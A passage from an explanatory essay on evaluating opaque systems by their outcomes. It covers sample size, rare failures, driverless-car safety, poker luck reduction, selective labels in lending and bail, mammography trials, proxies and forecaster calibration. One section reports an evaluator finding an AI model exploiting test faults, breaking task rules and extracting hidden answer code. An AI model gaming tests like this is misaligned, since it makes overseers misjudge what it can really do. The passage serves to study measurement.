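These numbers apply when we know the coin's rate exactly. If we also have to measure the alternative's rate, for instance by testing a second program on separate cases, telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 cases for each program.

### When a thousand cases are worth twenty

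The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so that knowing one result does not help to predict another. Real decisions often come in groups. A hospital might have 780 scans from 78 patients, ten each, and a patient whose anatomy confuses the program on one scan will probably confuse it on the next. When the groups are of equal size, statisticians correct for this with

effective number = number of cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

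where m is the number of cases in a group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten scans per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 780 scans are worth about 211 independent ones. The hospital would need nearly 2,900 scans to get the intended test.

In large groups, even a weak correlation can remove most of the evidence. Suppose a lender's program approves 1,000 loans in one year, and the state of the economy produces a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes. The divisor is then about 51, so the 1,000 loans provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. Approving more loans in the same year would hardly help, because they would share that year's economy. The lender needs results from more years, ideally including one when the economy was weak.

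### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. We cannot conclude that it is zero, or even below one in 300.

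Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, they would have to cover

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to show that the cars were better than people. If their true fatality rate was 20% lower, a test with 80% power would need about 11 billion miles.

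Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a more general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Safety requirements for critical aircraft systems can be as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

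They also put the problem in terms of what a clean record predicts. If we start out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible, and a system has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore one half. We would need to have already observed a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Someone with good reasons to expect high reliability can start from a more favourable assumption, but then much of the confidence comes from those reasons instead of the test. Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot establish that such systems are reliable enough, not that the systems are unreliable. They doubted that the other evidence available for software could make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

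### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance to make these calculations practical. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*).

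That mileage is far below 275 million, but the study also counted crashes with injuries, which are much more common than fatal ones, so it could detect a real difference in fewer miles. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason to want independent checks. The human figures also needed adjustment because drivers do not report every minor crash. Missing reports are less of a problem for serious crashes, which were few but showed a large difference.

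Even if nobody had died, 56.7 million miles would only put the upper bound on the death rate at 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, which would lower the bound to about 2.4, and its cars have driven much further since. Concluding that the cars also prevent deaths requires assuming that whatever reduces serious injuries reduces deaths too. That is plausible, but the mileage has not shown it.

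Someone also has to decide which crashes to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Few people would blame the Waymo. But if the human figures include every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, whoever was at fault, the Waymo figures must include this crash too. A company that decided which crashes to count only after this one happened would be tempted to leave it out.

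Waymo also keeps changing its software, so many versions of the driver drove these miles. If each version had to start from zero, none would build up enough miles. Adding the miles together assumes that updates don't introduce new dangers, and someone has to test that separately.

### Taking out some of the luck

More cases are not the only remedy for luck. A judge can often remove part of it without knowing anything about the machine's reasoning.

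The simplest way to reduce the number of results needed is to give both systems the same cases. Suppose one program is right on 85% of scans and another on 80%. If each reads a different set, it takes about 900 scans per program to detect the difference reliably, because one may happen to get easier patients. If both read the same scans, about 280 are enough. Suppose that on 78 out of 100 scans both are right, on 13 both are wrong, on 7 only the better program is right, and on 2 only the weaker one is. Only the 9 scans on which they differ help show which is better. The more their errors overlap, the fewer scans are needed, provided the judge has the true answers. If the judge instead shares errors with one of the programs, that overlap can ruin the comparison.

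Card players have long used the same idea in duplicate deals. At one table, a poker program plays strong cards against an opponent's weak ones. At another, it plays the weak cards against a second opponent who holds the strong ones. If the program wins €10 at the first table and loses €7 at the second, it has gained €3 overall, and better cards can't explain the gain, since each side held both hands. Some luck remains because the two opponents may play differently, and players sometimes deliberately choose at random, for example when deciding whether to bluff.

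The AIVAT method, introduced by Burch, Schmid and colleagues in *AIVAT* (2018), estimates how much luck each hand contained and subtracts it from the result. In a simple example, a program receives a strong or a weak hand with equal probability. An analyst estimates beforehand that the strong hand is worth +€8 and the weak one −€6, an average of +€1. Receiving the strong hand is then €7 of good luck, and the weak one €7 of bad luck.

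| Hand dealt | Actual result | Estimated luck | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +€10 | +€7 | +€3 |
| Weak | −€5 | −€7 | +€2 |
| Average | +€2.50 | €0 | +€2.50 |

The average is unchanged, but the adjusted results differ by €1 instead of €15, so measuring the average takes far fewer hands. The estimates don't have to be right for the average to stay the same. If the analyst had valued the hands at +€20 and €0, the luck would have been plus and minus €10, and the adjusted results would have been €0 and +€5, which still average €2.50. Poor estimates remove less of the variation, but they don't favour either side, because the luck term always averages zero over the possible deals.

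AIVAT treats the program's own random choices in the same way. If the program bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, the method compares the estimated value of the choice the program made with the average over all the choices it might have made. The judge needs the program's probabilities for each action, but not its reasons. Burch and colleagues found that the method could reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten in no-limit poker, where players may bet any amount they have.

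Two matches between poker programs and professionals show why such methods matter. In 2015, four professionals beat a program called Claudico by about 0.09 big blinds per hand over 80,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. In January 2017, Claudico's successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four specialists, two of whom had also played Claudico. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018).

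Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds. The average over 80,000 hands then has a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √80,000, or 0.053, so the professionals' lead over Claudico was only about 1.7 standard deviations. That falls short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, even after almost two weeks of play. Libratus's lead was about 3.4 standard deviations, which luck would very rarely produce. Libratus and its opponents also played duplicate deals, with the cards reversed between two groups of players.

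### Conditions outside the record

All these methods measure performance on the kinds of cases in the record. The match against Libratus had two players per table, so it could not show how well the program would play at a table of six. Waymo's 56.7 million miles came from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and the comparison left out motorways. Someone judging the cars in a city with heavy snow can't apply these crash rates without further reason to think the cars cope with snow.

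Performance can drop when conditions change, even if the task looks identical. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. On new images from the same two places, it ranked a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without 93.1% of the time. On images from hospitals in Indiana, it did so 81.5% of the time.

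The researchers found a likely reason. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network could identify an image's source almost perfectly. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861 on the first test, but that shortcut was useless in Indiana. A test on ten times as many images from the original two hospitals would have measured the 0.931 more precisely but would not have revealed the problem.

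## When results are missing or measure the wrong thing

Counting results only works when someone can observe them. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, and a court that jails a defendant never learns how he would have behaved if released. The records show these outcomes only for applicants who received loans and defendants who were released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision-making that people hope to improve.

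### Two hundred loans that nobody made

Suppose 1,000 people applied for loans. Loan officers granted 600 of them, and 60 of the borrowers (10%) defaulted. The lender then runs a machine on the old applications. It would also grant 600 loans, but 200 of them would go to people the officers refused.

| | Machine would grant | Machine would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers granted | 400 loans, 20 defaults | 200 loans, 40 defaults |
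| Officers refused | 200 applicants, outcome unknown | 200 applicants, outcome unknown |

If all 200 of the new borrowers repaid, the machine's default rate would be 20 ÷ 600, or 3.3%. If they all defaulted, it would be 220 ÷ 600, or 36.7%. The officers' rate of 10% lies between the two, so the record does not show whether they or the machine did better. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because 100,000 applications in these proportions would give the same range.

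The machine would replace 200 borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted, with 200 people whose outcomes are unknown. It would do better than the loan officers if fewer than 40 of those people defaulted.

Scored only on the 400 loans with known outcomes, the machine has a default rate of 5%, half the officers' rate. The officers also approved all 400 of those borrowers, so applying the 5% to the other 200 assumes that refused applicants are like accepted ones. But an officer may have refused someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a remark about losing a job. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring private information of this kind leads to misleading evaluations.

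*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions under which the lender could replace the range with a single estimate. Among applicants with the same recorded details, the officers' choices must be unrelated to who would repay, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of a loan. The lender could then use the results of similar people who got loans to estimate how the refused applicants would have done.

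The second assumption fails if the officers never lend to, for example, anyone with a recent bankruptcy, because then there are no similar borrowers to compare. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is to be expected when experts make the decisions. One response is to assume that applicants whom several experts consistently refuse would have defaulted. If every officer would have refused 120 of the 200 strangers, the machine's default rate is then at least 140 ÷ 600, or 23.3%. This assumption may be reasonable if the experts judge applicants well, but it rules out in advance that the machine has detected something they all missed.

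Selective labels can also make excessive caution look good. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that mistakes show up only after lenient decisions, which may push people to decide more harshly. A machine that lent only to the 50 safest applicants might have no defaults. Default rates are therefore comparable only between lenders that approve about the same share of applicants.

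### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

Comparing lenient and strict human decision-makers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the lender assigns applications to its officers at random. A lenient officer grants 800 of her 1,000 applications. A strict officer grants 600 of his 1,000, and 60 of those borrowers default. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of applicants should be alike.

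The lender can have the machine rank the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by risk and reject the riskiest 200. The lender already knows which of the remaining 600 defaulted. If 42 did, the machine's default rate is 7%, compared with the strict officer's 10% on the same number of loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced this method, called contraction. It doesn't require anyone to guess an unseen outcome, and it works even when officers use information that the machine lacks.

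Contraction can't show whether the machine would be right to accept any of the 200 people whom the lenient officer refused. Some of the machine's success may be due to her, because she had already removed those 200, perhaps using information that was not in the file. The method also requires applications to be assigned to officers randomly or nearly randomly. If the strict officer gets the difficult applications, his higher default rate is weak evidence about his judgment.

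*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the nearly random assignment of cases to bail judges to estimate what an algorithm could achieve. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so the study also examined other outcomes. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could be reduced at the same time.

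These are estimates of what would have happened, since no court had let the algorithm decide. The study that found most bail judges doing worse than an algorithm when they overrode it also relied on differences in leniency. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews what has happened in practice and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The simulation replaced the bail judges, whereas in real courts they only receive advice, so this finding doesn't refute it. But it suggests that a court should not expect the simulated gains just from buying the software.

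### Filling the gap on purpose

The lender could also estimate how many of the 200 strangers would default by lending to some of them. Suppose it picks 50 at random and 15 default, or 30%. At that rate, about 60 of all 200 would default, and the machine's default rate would be (20 + 60) ÷ 600, or 13.3%. With only 50 loans, the 30% could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, so the machine's rate is probably between 9% and 18%. That range is much narrower than 3.3% to 36.7%, but it still includes the officers' 10%.

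To get this information, the lender makes 15 bad loans. IBM Research (2021) proposed choosing applicants by adding the gains and losses on current cases to the value of better decisions later, with later gains counting for less. A lender can also give risky applicants a smaller chance of a loan than borderline ones. Someone accepted with a one-in-ten chance then counts as ten people in the estimate.

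Few people would accept a court releasing apparently dangerous defendants at random, but a trial can randomise whether the bail judge sees an algorithm's advice and leave the decision to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature, and in a random subset of cases they saw the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithmic score based on the defendant's age and criminal record.

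The trial could not reveal how people would have behaved if the bail judge had not required cash. It could still show whether the score reduced errors, because the unknown part cancels out. An error here means either releasing someone who goes on to offend or requiring cash from someone who would have behaved. Let N be the number of people in a group who would behave if released on a signature. The errors are then

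released people who offend + (N − released people who behave).

In an invented example, defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and bail judges see the score for only one group. The judges make an error when they release someone who offends or detain someone who would have behaved. Without the score, they release 700 people, of whom 100 offend and 600 behave. If N people in the group would behave when released, the judges wrongly detain N − 600 of them, which makes 100 + N − 600 = N − 500 errors in total. With the score, they also release 700, but only 85 offend and 615 behave, which makes N − 530 errors. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so the score prevents about 30 errors per 1,000 cases.

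In the actual trial, interim data on 1,891 cases showed no significant improvement. The bail judges agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw its recommendation, but their error rate stayed the same.

The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed, as in the loan example. The range was narrower here because fewer outcomes were missing. In the group without the score, bail judges required cash from 238 of 943 people, and the algorithm would have released only 89 of those 238 on a signature. The range was narrow enough to conclude that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the bail judges about who would fail to appear in court and who would commit a violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have behaved. A large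 language model also did worse than the bail judges.

This result and the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues support different conclusions, but they concern different algorithms and different measures of success. The Wisconsin error rate counts unnecessary cash bail the same as a violent crime by someone who was released. Someone who considers the crime much worse might prefer the stricter algorithm. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer Utah trial of the same assessment to compare bail judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone by expected utility, which can weight errors differently.

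### Judging mammogram reading by patient results

Breast cancer screening is the fullest example of judging an opaque system by what happens to patients. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared this practice with AI-supported readings (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI system sent scans it rated as low risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

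The researchers followed the women for two years to find cancers that both the system and the radiologists had missed at screening. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The AI group had 82 among 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000), and the other group had 93 among 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000).

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports this as a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish that the true rate was lower. With 175 interval cancers in total and no real difference between the groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13, and the observed gap was 11. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the new method as no worse if they could rule out an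 increase of more than 20%, and they could. Screening with the system also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so a result of "no worse" is valuable in itself.

The evidence for better detection is stronger. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the group without AI. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Sensitivity is hard to interpret here, though, because doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group over the whole period, when random assignment should have put about the same number in each group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra tumours would probably have surfaced after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the extra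 detections were mostly a real benefit because most of those tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should give better evidence, because cancers that the system really found early should be missing from them.

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test the system alone. Gommers said the results do not support replacing radiologists. The trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography device and fairly experienced radiologists. Within those limits, it could compare the two ways of reading mammograms without anyone knowing why the system rated a scan as risky.

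### When results take years

The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the last finished their two years of follow-up by December 2025. Hospitals deciding whether to use such a system could not wait that long. An interim analysis in 2023 covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with the system and 5.1 without, which was enough to suggest that detection had not worsened.

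Another option is to run the program on old scans whose outcomes are already on file. This is quick, but it brings back the selective labels problem, because earlier readers decided which women had biopsies. Hospitals can also prepare for later results by recording every recommendation with the program's version number. Otherwise, once the outcomes are known, they may not be able to tell which version made which recommendation.

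Researchers often use a proxy, a result they can measure now, in place of the one they care about. For example, interval cancers are a proxy for deaths from breast cancer. A proxy that predicts the final result well can still be misleading once someone starts to influence it.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 old loans. Of the 100 borrowers who missed a payment in the first six months, 40 later defaulted. Of the other 900, 45 defaulted, or 5%. Early missed payments are therefore a good warning sign. The lender then gives new borrowers a six-month payment holiday. Nobody can miss an early payment now, so predicting defaults from early missed payments would give only 50 among the next 1,000 borrowers. But if the holiday doesn't affect anyone's ability to repay, 85 will default, as before.

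To validate a proxy, researchers need cases where an intervention changed the proxy and they could see whether the final result changed too. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that randomised trials confirmed that early detection by mammography reduces deaths, and that interval cancers have a relatively poor prognosis. These findings make interval cancers a reasonable proxy, but they don't show how many deaths, if any, the AI system in the MASAI trial prevents.

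A newer version of a program can also improve on a measure with quick results without improving on one that takes longer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A hospital that looked only at the first group, which radiologists had already found, would see clear progress and miss the lack of improvement on interval cancers.

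Some proxies are wrong from the start. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care they need. If two people are equally ill but one lives far from a hospital and rarely goes, that person's care will cost less. A program could predict costs perfectly and still rank that patient's need too low, and a judge with only cost records would see no error. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't reveal this kind of bias. Researchers can sometimes detect it by comparing the proxy with other health outcomes, but they may need an experiment.

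### Passing without doing the work

The borrowers with the payment holiday weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a capable AI system may find an unintended way to score well on a test. In June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests or broke the rules of the task. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

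METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An attempt that involves cheating is a missing result, because nobody knows whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting all such attempts as failures gives the low end of a range, and counting them all as successes gives the high end, just as with the 200 strangers. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. In all three figures, any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success.

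METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond others of its time. When one scoring decision changes a score this much, it is a sign that the test no longer measures only the model's ability.

The tests may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model submits a change to the code and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the instructions didn't mention, so many correct solutions failed.

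OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But it amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Marking correct solutions as failures makes a model look worse than it is, but OpenAI also found results that made models look better than they are. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the instructions. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a detail from the software's later release notes, which it must have seen in training. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Success on a nearly impossible task is a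 warning that the model may have seen the answer before, and a judge can plant a few such tasks in a test to check for this.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Engineers who reviewed suspect tasks judged 34.1% of the full set broken. For 9.4% of the set, they said the main fault was that the tests checked too little, which lets incomplete work pass. About 25% had other main faults, most of which should make good solutions fail. If the engineers were right, the remaining tasks make up only about 75% of the set, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the 25%, either by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original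 code.

### Asking the people who would use the work

Even a sound test may check less than people want. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, also care whether a patch is readable and whether it breaks anything else. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches written by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only about 68% of the human ones.

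That 68% reflects how much maintainers' decisions vary, as the specialists' ratings did in the MYCIN study. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests would still have been rejected. Some were merely untidy, but some broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

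These models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after getting comments. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. But the study does show that a benchmark score can greatly overstate how much of a model's work is ready to use.

A judge who suspects such a gap can have experts review a random sample instead of everything. Suppose program A passes the tests on 80% of tasks and program B on 70%. A maintainer reviews 50 randomly chosen passes from each and accepts 25 of A's and 40 of B's. The estimated share of tasks with acceptable work is 0.80 × 25/50 = 40% for A and 0.70 × 40/50 = 56% for B. The difference is about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain the reversal. The maintainer should also review some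 of the failures, because tests like those OpenAI audited may have rejected good work, and more often from one program than from the other.

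## Why a good forecasting record does not prove knowledge

When a machine states probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 10% chance that a borrower will default, a judge can compare them with what happened. A single forecast reveals little, because even a perfect forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days should expect about 30 of them to be dry. The whole record reveals more, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still get a perfect score on one common measure.

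### Two ways to score a forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at a given probability happen with about that frequency. To check a rain forecaster, the judge takes all the days given a 70% chance of rain, sees whether it rained on about 70% of them, and does the same for every other probability the forecaster gave.

The Brier score measures how far each forecast was from the event itself. Counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0,

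Brier score = average of (forecast − what happened)².

A lower Brier score is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a simple case to show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day.

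| Forecaster | Odd days (rain) | Even days (dry) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sees the pattern but is too cautious | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days, but has no idea which days those are. The cautious forecaster is badly calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score reflects this because it is the sum of two parts:

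Brier score = calibration error + refinement error.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. Refinement error measures how evenly those days are split between wet and dry. If it rains on a fraction f of them, their refinement error is f × (1 − f), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 if the days are all wet or all dry.

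A listener who knows nothing about weather can correct a forecaster's calibration error. After a few weeks, the listener will notice that it always rains when the cautious forecaster says 75%, and can read "75%" as "100%". Foster and Hart prove that a version of this works for any forecaster and any weather. If the listener replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast, the Brier score falls in the long run by at least the original calibration error. The listener cannot improve the forecasts of someone who always says 50%, because those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Expertise is the ability to tell days when rain is likely from days when it is not, and calibration alone does not measure that ability.

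Calibration still protects people who act on the forecasts from one kind of regret. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that, looking back over all the days with the same forecast, they could not have done noticeably better by taking some other action on all of them. Suppose the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella costs €1 and getting wet costs €4. Someone who hears "50%" every day should always carry one, which costs €1 a day, because never carrying one would cost an average of €2 a day. But someone who listens to the forecaster who knows the pattern can carry one only on rainy days, at an average cost of €0.50 a day.

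### Staying calibrated without knowing anything

A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated only if it rains on half the days. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated in the long run, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, by choosing forecasts partly at random. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

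The forecaster must randomise to guard against a hypothetical opponent, whom Hart calls the rainmaker, who decides the weather each day. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the rainmaker can work out the next forecast and make it rain exactly when that forecast is below 50%. As *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out, the forecasts are then always off by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who draws forecasts at random can avoid this if the rainmaker must choose the weather without seeing the draw.

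Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version of the method, in which the forecaster only ever says 25% or 75%. The judge applies a rough standard: it should rain on no more than half of the 25% days and on at least half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps two running totals:

A = rainy days among the 25% days − half the number of 25% days

B = half the number of 75% days − rainy days among the 75% days.

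A positive total means its forecast is failing the standard. If B is zero or negative, the forecaster says 75%, because a mistake with that forecast is tolerable. If B is positive but A is not, the forecaster says 25%. If both totals are positive, the forecaster says 25% with probability B ÷ (A + B) and 75% otherwise, so the worse forecast is used less often.

Suppose A is 2 and B is 6. The forecaster says 25% with probability 3/4. If it rains, there is a 3/4 chance that A rises to 2.5 and a 1/4 chance that B falls to 5.5. If it stays dry, there is a 3/4 chance that A falls to 1.5 and a 1/4 chance that B rises to 6.5. A² + B² starts at 40. Its average after the next day is 40.25 whether it rains or stays dry, so the rainmaker gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

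The same cancellation happens whenever both totals are positive, and the other cases are no worse. So if we count negative totals as zero, the sum of squares grows by at most 0.25 a day on average. After 10,000 days the sum averages at most 2,500, so neither total should exceed about 50 on average. Fifty is 0.5% of the days, and this percentage shrinks as the record grows.

A stricter judge wants the 25% days to be wet about 25% of the time. With more forecasts to choose from, the forecaster can satisfy this judge too. Hart proves that N³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N. So 1,000 days, or less than three years of daily forecasts, are enough for a gap of ten percentage points, and a million days are enough for a gap of one percentage point.

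None of this makes the forecasts useful. In the alternating weather, the forecaster in Pomatto's simple version would say 75% every day. It would rain on half of those days, which just meets the rough standard. But the Brier score would be 0.3125, which is worse than the score for always saying 50%.

### Why other tests have the same weakness

Replacing calibration with another test will not help if the judge wants to be fair to every possible expert. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) covers any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, reaches a verdict in finite time, and is very likely to pass someone who gives the correct probabilities, whatever those are. It shows that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with almost the same probability on every sequence of outcomes.

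In the proof, the test is a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and the rainmaker tries to prevent it. Suppose a true expert always has at least a 95% chance of passing. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's plan, including any probabilities in it, could become a true expert by announcing those probabilities. So for every plan, the forecaster has a reply that gives at least a 95% chance of passing.

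The forecaster needs one strategy that works against every plan, and having a good reply to each plan does not usually guarantee that such a strategy exists. As Hart puts it, every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that the guarantee does hold in finite games where players can randomise. For example, one player hides a coin heads or tails up and the other guesses which. A guesser who knew how often the hider chose heads could win at least half the time by naming the likelier side. A guesser who knows nothing can also win half the time, against any hider, by tossing another coin.

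Sandroni used a more general version of the theorem. The argument depends on several assumptions:

- A true expert must be likely to pass whatever process produces the weather.
- The judge must reach a verdict after a finite number of days.
- The forecaster must know the test and be able to randomise, and the weather must not react to the random draw before the forecast is made.
- The judge must assess one forecaster alone, from the forecasts and outcomes.
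- The forecaster must have enough computing power to find the strategy, which the theorem doesn't make easy.

Shmaya later showed that dropping the time limit does not help a judge who sees only one forecaster's day-by-day predictions.

The first assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the rainmaker tosses a coin once to choose between a climate with a 90% chance of rain each day and one with a 10% chance. Someone who knows this arrangement, but not how the coin landed, should forecast a 50% chance of rain on the first day and, if it rains, 82% on the second. These are the correct probabilities given what anyone could learn from the weather so far, so a test that passes every true expert must pass this person too. The argument therefore still holds if the rainmaker picks a climate at random.

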